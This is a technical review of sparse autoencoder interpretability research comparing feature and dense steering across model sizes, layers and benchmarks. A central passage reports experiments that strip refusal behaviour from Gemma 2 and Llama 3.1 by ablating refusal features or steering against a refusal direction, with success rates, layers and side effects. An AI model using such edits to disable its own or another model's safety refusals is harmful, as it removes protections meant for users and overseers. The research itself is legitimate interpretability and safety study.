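An edit that changes nothing scores 0 on the first part and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. An edit that turns Paris into Tokyo in every respect also averages 0.5. A method that learned its own directions for the task reached 0.87. Because the mask is trained on 7,000 examples and can select many features, a good score shows that some group of features separates country from language, but not that any single feature represents either one.

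Steering can also succeed when it changes only part of a concept. Karvonen and colleagues therefore added two tests based on ablation, which removes a concept completely only if the researchers have found all of its features. In spurious correlation removal, a classifier learns to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it relies partly on gender. The researchers ablate about 20 gender features and check the classifier on a balanced set:

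score = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

If ablation raises accuracy from 60% to 75% and an unbiased classifier reaches 90%, the score is 0.5. In targeted probe perturbation, ablating the features for dentists should lower the accuracy of a classifier for dentists but not one for architects. Both tests apply classifiers to the edited activations without running the rest of the model, so they cannot detect side effects in the text the model generates.

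### SAEBench by model and layer

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven types on a middle layer of Pythia 160M and of Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features. Larger dictionaries gave better reconstructions and higher explanation scores, but most types of SAE separated concepts less well. They did worse on absorption and spurious correlation removal, probably because concepts had split across several features. The main exception was the Matryoshka SAE, which learns coarse and fine features together.

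The team also tested the Gemma Scope SAEs at three layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with up to a million features. Dictionary size had much the same effects in both models, and some differences between layers were also similar. Features at later layers were better at detecting concepts, but here too, good detection did not mean that an edit would work. Suppressing biology features to remove the models' knowledge of hazardous biology worked best at earlier layers and almost completely failed at the last layer tested, about three quarters of the way through each model.

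Ablating first-letter features on the word itself also has no effect in later layers, because by then the model has copied the information to the last token position. Karvonen and colleagues therefore dropped ablation from their absorption measure, so that the measure can be applied at every layer.

Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B were difficult to compare. Reconstruction followed similar trends in both, but the measures based on known concepts did not. For example, Matryoshka SAEs had an advantage in removing spurious correlations only in Gemma. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that Pythia represents concepts such as professions only weakly. If so, a low score in a small model may reflect missing knowledge rather than poorly separated features, as with Billa's accuracy scores.

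### Explanation scores in random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanation scores measure how cleanly a model has learned its concepts. If they do, SAEs trained on a network that has learned nothing should score badly. The study used Pythia models from 70M to 6.9B parameters, with SAEs trained on each trained model and on three random versions of it. One version was the model before any training. The other two had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, and one of these kept the trained token embeddings. As a control, they also ran the trained model on noise, drawing a new random vector every time a token occurred.

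Explanation scores rose with model size in the trained models and in all the random versions, but not in the control. The random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained model at 70M, but the gap narrowed in larger models. The rise in scores is therefore not evidence that larger models learn cleaner features. Heap and colleagues suspect that scores rose because the larger models' SAEs had larger dictionaries, with narrower features that are easier to describe. Every SAE had 64 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, so the dictionary grew from about 33,000 features at 70M to 262,000 at 6.9B.

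Random networks can produce features that make sense because text itself is sparse, in that any passage contains only a few of the possible words and topics. Suppose the input vector is x = Dz, where z is a list of mostly zero activations and the columns of D are directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The activations z are unchanged and only the directions are new, so an SAE can still find them. In small experiments, the sparse structure also remained after passing through a random MLP, which is closer to a real layer than a single matrix is. The experiments suggest that random networks may also make their inputs sparser, and Heap and colleagues leave open whether this matters more than the preservation of existing sparse structure.

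What did separate trained from random models was how many different tokens each feature responded to. The team measured this with token entropy:

token entropy = −sum over tokens of p · log p

Here p is the share of the feature's activation that falls on a given token. The entropy is zero for a feature active on only one token, and with base-2 logarithms it is 2 for a feature spread evenly over four tokens. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, but in random models it was generally lower and did not rise. One feature at layer 24 of a random 6.9B model had a description about professional responsibilities, but its strongest examples all contained the word "tasks".

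High entropy alone does not show that a feature is abstract, because entropy was also high in the noise control. Of the 6.9B models, only the trained one had features with both high entropy and a good explanation score. Counting such features at each model size would test the claim better than averaging explanation scores.

Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar check at layer 10 of Pythia 1B. SAEs for the trained model were clearly better at detecting concepts and removing spurious correlations, but only slightly better on explanation scores. The random model scored higher on targeted probe perturbation, which measures how much classifier accuracy falls after ablation, but its classifiers were less accurate to begin with. The team warns against comparing this score between models. The warning also applies to comparisons between small and large trained models, whose classifiers are likely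 to differ in accuracy too.

### SAEs with random parts

A different check keeps the trained model and makes part of the SAE random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with three baselines. The first has fixed, random decoder directions. The second starts with random decoder directions and lets them change during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction. The third has a fixed, random encoder.

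| Measure | Baselines with random parts | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Explanation score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| RAVEL editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The RAVEL result matters most for feature editing, because it suggests that an SAE can pass an editing test without having learned the model's own features. The trained mask may explain some of this. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, training may select a group that passes the test even if no single feature is meaningful.

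The second baseline came close to full training on reconstruction and explanation scores, but its SAE can still learn a lot. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can reach 0.6 with a target at right angles to that point. By comparison, two random directions in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. This baseline's good scores are therefore weaker evidence against the tests than those of the fully frozen baselines.

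Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data, where the true features are known. They packed 3,200 feature directions into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Every SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four types recovered 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most common. The best type, TopK, recovered 43%, and it recovered 99.9% when all features were equally common.

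The bias towards common features could hide some of what larger models gain. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries before features for them appear. If the extra concepts in a larger model are mostly rare, an SAE of ordinary size may miss them, even if the model separates them well.

### Larger models need larger dictionaries

The most direct evidence on how SAEs scale with the model comes from Gao and colleagues' 2024 work at OpenAI. They trained TopK SAEs on a series of models of increasing size that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup, five sixths of the way through each. With 32 active features per token, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. Adding features also helped less. The error roughly follows

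error = A · n^(−α) + B

where n is the number of features, α is the rate of improvement and B is an error that no dictionary size removes. For GPT-4 with 50 active features, their fit gives an α of about 0.18, so doubling the dictionary removes about 12% of the part that can shrink. In the comparison between models, α was lower for larger ones.

Larger models may use more concepts on each token, in which case 32 features cover a smaller share of them, so this result does not mean that larger models have more tangled features. Poorer reconstruction still affects editing, because a feature edit cannot change the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Even with an SAE of 16 million features, replacing GPT-4's activations with their reconstructions made its predictions only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of its compute.

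Any choice of dictionary size therefore biases a comparison between models. If the dictionaries are the same size, the larger model gets a worse reconstruction. Giving the larger model a bigger dictionary increases splitting and absorption, but this is an effect of the dictionary rather than the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares dictionaries of about 16,000 and 33,000 features for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. Some features in the larger dictionary were new, and adding them to the smaller one improved its reconstructions. Others closely resembled features in the smaller dictionary, and adding them made its reconstructions worse.

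Some comparisons change the model size and the dictionary size at once. *SAE-FiRE* (2025) uses SAE features to predict whether a company's earnings will surprise analysts. Accuracy rose from 79.3% with Gemma 2 2B to 80.1% with the 9B model, which the paper attributes to the larger model's richer representations. But the dictionary also grew, from 16,000 features to 131,000, and the best predictions used 1,500 features with the 2B model and 4,500 with the 9B. The larger dictionary alone could explain the small gain.

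The benefit of larger dictionaries also depends on the layer. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) measured this benefit at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 Gemma Scope SAEs. In both models, α started high, fell in the middle layers and peaked about five sixths of the way through, where it was within about 0.03 of the GPT-4 value. Comparisons of α between models therefore also need to match layers by relative depth. Zaher and colleagues fitted each model separately, and most layers had only two dictionary sizes, so their results do not show whether α falls with model size in Gemma.

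Their explanation is that activations lie on curved surfaces, which a sum of a few straight directions can only approximate. The curvature of the activations at each layer predicted α well. Together, curvature and the number of independent directions in which activations vary locally accounted for at least 83% of the variation between layers in blocks held out of the fit. In tests on 150 artificial surfaces, the number of directions mainly determined how fast error fell as dictionaries grew, and curvature mainly determined how much error remained at the largest size.

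The idea of a well-separated feature is also less clear when a model represents a concept along a curve. Models seem to represent some cyclic concepts, such as the days of the week, along a circle. An SAE has to cover the circle with several features, so a concept that the model represents cleanly can look split.

### A comparison of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B

*An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of size. It compares GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) with Gemma 2 9B on 241 matched sets of texts that express the same content in different ways. One set contains "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight". The analysis is a search for specialist features, which are active on one form of a topic and seldom on unrelated texts.

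If specialist features tracked meaning, different wordings of a topic should share them. The post measures this with Jaccard overlap, the number of features two lists share divided by the number of distinct features across the two lists.

| | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers tested | 6, 8, 10, 11 of 12 | 23, 30, 37, 41 of 42 |
| Share of features active on a text | About 1% | About 7–38% |
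| Overlap of specialists between wordings | 0.151 | 0.181 |
| Pairs of wordings with no shared specialist | 6 of 19 | 7 of 19 |
| Selectivity (Cohen's d) | 5.11 | 7.22 |
| Highest flip rate after ablation | 58% (German, layer 10) | 91% (Spanish, layer 37) |

The overlap is low in both models, which suggests that specialists mostly respond to the form of a text. The difference between the models is tiny. Two lists of five features have an overlap of 0.11 if they share one feature and 0.25 if they share two, so both models' averages correspond to between one and two shared features. Gemma's higher selectivity comes mainly from a few categories, and the two models are similar in most categories.

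By another measure in the post, however, the smaller model, GPT-2, separates topics better than Gemma. The post compared all feature activations and found that texts on the same topic had higher cosine similarity than texts on different topics in both models, but the gap was nearly 0.4 in GPT-2 and only 0.13 in Gemma. The post attributes the smaller gap to Gemma's larger number of active features, which makes all texts look more alike.

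That number may be an artefact of the token that marks the start of a text. The Gemma Scope SAEs, which cover these layers, were trained without this token, so SAEBench leaves it out. If the comparison included it, the SAEs may have produced many meaningless activations on it.

The post's method of selecting specialists has a similar problem. For both models, it counted a feature as active on a text if its activation was at least 5.0. The post argues that the exact threshold hardly matters because it is the same for all features and categories. This is reasonable within one model, but the scale of activations depends on the model and on how its SAE was trained. If typical activations were 3 in one model and 30 in the other, a threshold of 5 would keep only unusually strong activations in the first and nearly all activations in the second.

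Neither model has a clear advantage in the ablation results. Ablation set specialists to zero, and the flip rate is how often this changed the model's top prediction. In GPT-2, ablation affected the output in 4 of 12 conditions for mathematics and 3 of 32 for other topics. In Gemma, it did so in 2 of 12 for mathematics and 4 of 32 for other topics. Flip rates were near zero for formal English at every layer of both models, and the table shows the peaks. The post concludes that asking when each model responds to edits is more useful than asking which one responds more.

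A flip can also mean different things in the two models. GPT-2 solved none of the basic arithmetic problems in the series' previous post, while Gemma solved them all. A small edit may be enough to change the top prediction of a model that is guessing, but changing a confident correct answer takes a large one.

The layers are the best-matched part of the design, with relative depths of 0.50 to 0.92 in GPT-2 and 0.55 to 0.98 in Gemma. But the models also differ in architecture, training data and tokenizer, and their SAEs differ in training and sparsity. Even a large and consistent difference in feature separation between the two models could have come from any of these rather than from size.

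### Whether models of different sizes share features

Gemma 2 2B and 9B make a better pair because they belong to one family and use the same tokenizer. In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs trained on the two models contain the same features. For each pair of layers, they matched every feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activations correlated most closely with its own, using each feature once. They then compared the matched features' weights using SVCCA and RSA. SVCCA looks for combinations of dimensions in the two models that vary together across the matched features. RSA checks whether features that are close together in one model are also close together in the other.

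SVCCA peaked at 0.73 between layer 14 of the 2B model and layer 19 of the 9B model, both near the middle. It was about 0.35 in early layers and fell near the end of the 9B model. Randomly paired features had an average SVCCA of at most 0.034, so the SVCCA match is far better than chance. RSA also peaked in the middle, but at only 0.22.

Matching better than chance is weak evidence, however, because features that respond to the same word would match even if the models had little else in common, and the random networks of Heap and colleagues had many such features. Repeating the comparison with a random network would show how much of the match comes from the text alone. As with matching between layers, the score also needs to be compared with the score for two SAEs for the same model. *Position* (2025) reports agreement of 0.57 to 0.79 between SAEs trained separately on layer 12 of Gemma 2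 2B, depending on the type of SAE, but its measure is not on the same scale as SVCCA, so these figures cannot provide that comparison.

The pattern across layers also depends on the measure. The correlation between matched features' activations was highest for some early and late layers. It reached 0.74 between layer 22 of the 2B model and layer 39 of the 9B after the team removed features for things like punctuation. Features in early and late layers may respond to the same tokens in both models even if their directions are not arranged similarly.

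Features shared by the two models may still be poorly separated, since both models could mix the same concepts in the same way. Son and colleagues suggest that researchers could develop interpretability tools on the 2B model and use them unchanged on the 9B, but they did not test any edits. The low RSA scores are a reason for caution, because they suggest that a feature often has different neighbours in the two models. Khan and colleagues found that a feature's neighbours affect how strongly it has to be steered, so a coefficient that works in the 2B model could be wrong for the matching feature in the 9B.

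## Whether feature edits are cleaner than dense edits at each size

An edit is clean if it changes the intended behaviour and little else. A feature edit should be cleaner than a dense one, because a dense direction includes everything that differs between the two sets of prompts used to compute it. Experiments comparing the two have produced conflicting results, largely because they control for different things.

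### AxBench on Gemma 2 2B and 9B

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAE steering with dense steering, prompting and fine-tuning at two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer they took 500 concepts from published descriptions of Gemma Scope features, and a language model wrote training texts with and without each concept. For each concept, the steered model answered ten instructions at each of 14 steering strengths. They used five of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to score the model at that strength.

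The score is the usual harmonic mean of the grades for concept, instruction-following and fluency. Grades of 2, 1 and 1 give a score of 1.2, and a 0 on any of the three makes the score 0.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative depth | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Trained dense direction | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
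| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

The difference of means, the ordinary dense direction, beat the SAE feature in both models, and its lead depended on layer rather than model size. It scored 1.7 times as high as the SAE feature at the earlier layer in both models, and at the later layer 1.2 times as high in the 2B model and 1.1 times as high in the 9B. Prompting scores rose by about half from the 2B model to the 9B while SAE steering scores hardly changed, so SAE steering fell further behind prompting in the larger model.

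AxBench also tested how well each method detects a concept in text, measured by AUROC, the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher reading than a text without it. Features chosen by their descriptions scored about 0.75 in the 2B model and 0.65 in the 9B. Features chosen using labelled texts scored 0.91 to 0.92 in both models, so the drop in the 9B model came from the descriptions, not the dictionary. But the features chosen using labelled texts steered no better than those chosen by description, and slightly worse at three of the four layers.

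Wu and colleagues accept that the SAE scores are low partly because the descriptions tend to be about single tokens. When Arad and colleagues selected features by output score, SAE steering in the 9B model did better than the difference of means, although this selection also removed the concepts whose features did badly.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the descriptions with tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They matched features to these tags and tuned the strength separately for each feature. At layers 17 and 32 of the 9B model, the only size they tested, features for several of the forums scored close to AxBench's LoRA scores of about 0.6. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, so part of the gain came from easier concepts. The result shows that AxBench underrated features, but it doesn't show that features beat dense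 directions, because Jørgensen and Hansen built no dense directions for these concepts.

Dense steering has improved as well. The preference-trained vectors that Wu and colleagues built later more than doubled the difference-of-means score at all four layers. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, noticed that a prompt changes the residual stream strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Their method learns a strength for each token:

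added vector = α · ReLU(x · w + b) · z

Here x is the residual-stream vector, w and b turn it into a strength, z is the steering direction and α sets the overall level. On AxBench the method compares favourably with prompting. It has the same form as a single SAE feature, with w as the encoder direction and z as the decoder direction, but training fits it to one labelled concept, while an SAE learns to reconstruct activations in general. Much of the gap between the two kinds of edit may therefore come from their training objectives.

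### Three ways to match two edits

AxBench compares methods at their best, after tuning each one separately. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, asked how much each edit achieves relative to the disturbance it causes. They tried to reduce refusal in four instruction-tuned models (Gemma 2 at 2B, 9B and 27B, and Llama 3.1 8B). The feature edit ablated a group of refusal-related features at one layer, while the dense edit pushed against a refusal direction at every layer, as is common practice.

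Luo and colleagues matched the edits in three ways:

- **By behaviour.** Both edits reduce refusal equally often, and the comparison is between the damage they do to other abilities.
- **By size.** Both edits change the residual-stream vector by the same fraction of its length, and the comparison is between their effects.
- **By layer.** Both edits act at the same layer, in addition to having the same size.

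Matching edits by size alone can mislead when one acts at one layer and the other at all 42, because part of the all-layer edit's size comes from layers where it may have little effect. In the smallest size band for the 9B model, the all-layer edit had a coefficient of only 0.05 at each layer, while a dense edit of about the same measured size at layer 20 alone had a coefficient of 0.16.

Strong edits can also distort the measurement of refusal. After Luo and colleagues ablated 3,200 features in the 9B model, only 31% of its responses were coherent, yet a safety classifier counted many of the incoherent ones as reduced refusal. The team therefore counted a response only if it also passed an automatic check for length, varied wording and repetition. One person read 30 responses that the classifier had counted but the check had rejected, and found all 30 meaningless. Of 30 that passed the check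 after a smaller ablation, 25 were genuine. The team also used a second classifier to test whether each response carried out the request.

### The 2B model

When the two edits were the same size, the feature edit in Gemma 2 2B appeared to reduce refusal more often than the all-layer dense edit, by 6 to 17 percentage points. But accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 44 to 50 points lower than with the dense edit, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was 12 to 19 points lower.

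The second classifier did not confirm the effect on refusal either. With 1,600 features ablated, the first classifier counted 47.7% of responses as reduced refusal and the second only 0.8%. For a dense edit of the same size, the figures were 42.3% and 36.3%. Luo and colleagues measured the agreement between the classifiers with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.01 for the feature edit and 0.46 for the dense edit. The test prompts are unlikely to have caused the disagreement, because both classifiers gave similar counts for Llama 3.1 8B on prompts from the same source (35.5% and 34.7% after ablating 1,600 features).

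Luo and colleagues conclude that results from small models should not be extrapolated to larger ones, but their experiment does not show that the model's small size caused the failure. Removing hundreds of features at once can damage reasoning in a larger model too. In the 9B model, ablating 1,600 random features cut GSM8K accuracy from 70% to 38%, while MMLU accuracy fell by only about one point. The SAE may also have partly caused the failure, since Gemma Scope's SAEs for the 2B model were trained on the base version and the team edited the instruction-tuned one.

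The contrast between GSM8K and MMLU also suggests that researchers can miss side effects if they test only some abilities. Raj found the same problem with dense edits. Some stayed within a limit set on the protected benchmarks but still degraded abilities that the limit didn't cover.

### The 9B model

When the feature and dense edits to Gemma 2 9B were matched by behaviour, they did similar damage at the weaker setting. At the stronger setting, the feature edit lowered scores by about 2 points more on MMLU and 5 points more on GSM8K. When the edits were matched by size instead, the feature edit reduced refusal 7 to 10 points more often than the all-layer dense edit, with no measurable loss of ability except in the largest size band.

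This advantage reversed when both edits acted at layer 20. Luo and colleagues tried two dense edits there. One used the full refusal direction, and the other used only the part of it that the ablated features' decoder directions can express, which was 68% to 84% of the full direction's length. The table gives the share of responses that counted as reduced refusal, with the second classifier's figure in brackets.

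| Size of edit | Feature ablation | Dense, layer 20 | Dense, restricted to the features' directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 13.5% (13.7%) | 17.0% (16.4%) | 14.2% (14.0%) |
| 0.20 | 16.3% (14.9%) | 22.1% (20.3%) | 20.0% (15.7%) |
| 0.31 | 20.9% (14.5%) | 49.6% (38.2%) | 41.4% (29.1%) |

In the largest band, the feature edit also lost 11 to 12 points more on GSM8K than either dense edit. The restricted edit is the most informative comparison because it could use only directions that the features supply. The SAE contained most of what was needed to reduce refusal, and the weakness was in the ablation. The ablation likely did worse because setting 1,600 features to zero removes everything they were contributing. Much of that change is probably in directions other than the refusal direction, so it makes the edit larger and adds side effects without affecting refusal.

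Two edits of the same size at the same layer can still spread the change differently over the tokens. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, computed the activations of the same features in two ways, with the SAE's encoder and with a separate fit that reconstructed the vector at least as well. They used each version to push a model from "is" to "are" or the reverse. In Llama 3.1 8B, the encoder's version changed the answer on 175 of 304 inputs. When the fitted version was scaled to the same total length, it failed to change the answer on 11 of those 175 inputs and changed it on one other. When it was scaled instead to move the output probabilities equally far, it agreed with the encoder's version on all 304.

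That second scaling is not always better. In a small test of "himself" and "herself" in Gemma 2 2B, matching the length at each token position gave the closest agreement. The choice of scaling could matter for the gaps of 1 to 6 points in the first two rows of the table, but it is much less likely to explain the gaps of 20 to 29 points in the last row.

Feature edits did no better when the aim was to increase refusal. The unedited 9B model answered 91% of a set of requests that it should have refused. Using a dense direction to bring this down to 30% lowered the model's GSM8K score by about 3 points, while amplifying features to get the same reduction lowered it by 19. Luo and colleagues suggest using feature edits to remove a behaviour and dense edits to add one. Their results at layer 20 contradict the advice about removal, since dense edits did better at that too.

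### Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B

The feature edit's advantage looks much larger in the other two models, but in both, Luo and colleagues compared it only with the dense edit that acts at every layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the feature edit reduced refusal 30 to 38 points more often than a dense edit of equal size. The dense edit barely worked at any strength, reaching 5.7% even at more than twice the size of the largest feature edit. The team attributes this to the way Llama represents refusal. Acting at every layer could also be the problem, since a dense edit of a given size worked better in Gemma 2 9B when it acted at layer 20 alone.

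In Gemma 2 27B, the feature edit appears to win on every measure.

| Edit | Size | Reduced refusal | Coherent responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate 400 features | 0.30 | 27% | 96% |
| Ablate 800 features | 0.29 | 53% | 98% |
| Ablate 1,600 features | 0.28 | 75% | 98% |
| Dense, all layers, coefficient 0.05 | 0.60 | 43% | 88% |
| Dense, all layers, coefficient 0.075 | 0.85 | 7% | 16% |

However, the weakest dense edit was twice as large as any of the feature edits, and the team tested no smaller dense edits. A coefficient of 0.05 produced an edit of size about 0.15 in the 9B model but 0.60 in the 27B, so a range of coefficients that suited one model started too high for the other. A dense edit of size 0.28 might have reduced refusal and kept the text coherent.

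The 27B model also ran in 4-bit form, which saves memory by storing each weight less precisely. Unedited, it solved only 12% of the GSM8K problems, too few to show whether an edit damaged its reasoning. The second classifier's comparison covers only the other three models. The apparent growth of the advantage from 9B to 27B therefore depends on the weakest of the four comparisons. The 9B result also shows how much such an advantage can depend on the baseline.

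AxBench steered at the same layer with every method, which gives the layer-matched comparison at 2B that Luo and colleagues did not run. The ordinary dense direction also did better than the features in that comparison. Neither study has a layer-matched comparison above 9B.

### Layers 10 to 30 of the 9B model

Luo and colleagues also ablated 800 refusal-related features at each of five layers of Gemma 2 9B. The last column shows the rate of reduced refusal divided by the size of the edit.

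| Layer | Relative depth | Size | Reduced refusal | GSM8K | Rate / size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 7.5% | 73% | 0.18 |
| 15 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 17.5% | 71% | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 17.0% | 72% | 0.83 |
| 25 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 27.5% | 72% | 0.99 |
| 30 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 29.0% | 74% | 1.24 |

The edit worked at every layer from 15 to 30, more than a third of the network, and GSM8K accuracy stayed close to the unedited model's 70%. This is strong evidence against the idea that refusal can be edited only within a few layers. However, the effect for a given edit size rose with each step deeper into the network, and layer 10 had the largest edit but the smallest effect.

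The scan does not show where the usable range ends. The trend may reverse beyond layer 30, since Khan and colleagues found that features for increasing refusal in the same model were much harder to steer at layer 36 than at layer 20. The scan also does not show that each layer processes refusal separately, since ablations at layers 15 and 30 could interrupt the same signal in the residual stream.

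Ablating single features one at a time at layer 20 had almost no effect, reducing refusal in at most 4% of responses and by less than 0.2% on average. The edit that the study calls localised is therefore localised by layer, but it involves hundreds of features.

### Predicting collateral effects before an edit

If some features steer more cleanly than others, researchers would like to find them without testing every one. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict collateral effects from a feature's own properties. The study covers 300 features in each of four models. Duan added each feature's decoder direction at the last token of many texts, with a coefficient of 1, and measured two things:

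stability = average of |cos(change in logits on one text, average change in logits)|

collateral per effect = number of later features that moved by more than 0.05 / length of the change in logits

A feature with a stability of 1 pushes the output along the same line on every text. If steering moves 12 features at a later layer and changes the logits by a vector of length 4, collateral per effect is 3.

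A linear model fitted to some of the features predicted the results for the rest. Its predictors included how close a feature's decoder direction is to its neighbours, which other features are active at the same time, and how strongly the direction affects the logits when passed straight through the output projection. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual number of later features moved was 0.56 in GPT-2 Small, 0.61 in Pythia 70M, 0.38 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.63 in Llama 3.1 8B. These predictions were more accurate than those based only on how often or how strongly a feature is active.

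Duan then used the predictions to pick a clean group and a messy group of features in each model, and steered both on new text. The table gives the results for the main set of predictors in each model, with the clean group first. An asterisk marks a significant difference in favour of the clean group.

| Model | Layers after the edit | Stability (clean, messy) | Collateral per effect (clean, messy) |
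|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 1 | 0.88, 0.80* | 0.68, 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small | 4 | 0.61, 0.54* | 3.49, 4.01* |
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 | 0.17, 0.21 | 0.43, 0.45* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 0.22, 0.21 | 0.21, 0.28* |

The predictions helped in every model, but only in GPT-2 did they improve both measures. In Gemma the gain was very small.

The procedure transfers between models better than its predictions do, so a rule learned on GPT-2 would probably predict poorly in Gemma. Duan fitted a new linear model for each language model, and the most useful property differed each time. In GPT-2 it was crowding, meaning how close a decoder direction is to its nearest neighbours, and steering crowded features changed more of the later features. In Llama, the strength of the direct effect on the logits best predicted collateral effects. In Gemma, no single property predicted well, and the best one, the length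 of the encoder direction, predicted stability rather than collateral effects.

Khan and colleagues found that crowded features needed smaller steering coefficients in Gemma 2. If steering crowded features also disturbs more of their neighbours, as in GPT-2, the features that need the smallest coefficients could be among the least clean to edit. But crowding only weakly predicted collateral effects in Gemma 2 2B, so the two findings may not both hold in the same model.

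Even within one model, the predictions depend on the SAE. Duan repeated the Llama experiment on the same layers and texts with an SAE of about 128,000 features instead of 32,000. The properties still predicted side effects, though somewhat less well. But selecting features no longer reduced collateral effects. It improved only stability, and the set of predictors was different. Differences between the four models could therefore come from their SAEs as much as from the models themselves.

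For the same reason, the table is poor evidence about size. Stability is far lower in the two larger models, but they also have more layers after the edit, with 13 in Gemma and 15 in Llama compared with one in Pythia 70M. These later layers can alter the effect from text to text, so the lower stability may not mean that features become less reliable as models grow. Hoang and colleagues likewise found that very few features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B changed the logits in a consistent direction. Collateral per effect depends on the scale of each SAE's activations and of each model's logits, so it cannot be used to rank the models, even though it seems to favour the largest.

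The edits were also weak. In Llama 3.1 8B, a direction of length 1 at layer 16 changes the residual-stream vector by only about 6% of its length, far below the useful range for the Eiffel Tower feature in that model. When Duan varied the coefficient in GPT-2, the clean features were still more stable at 0.5, 1 and 2, but at 2 their advantage in collateral effects was no longer significant.
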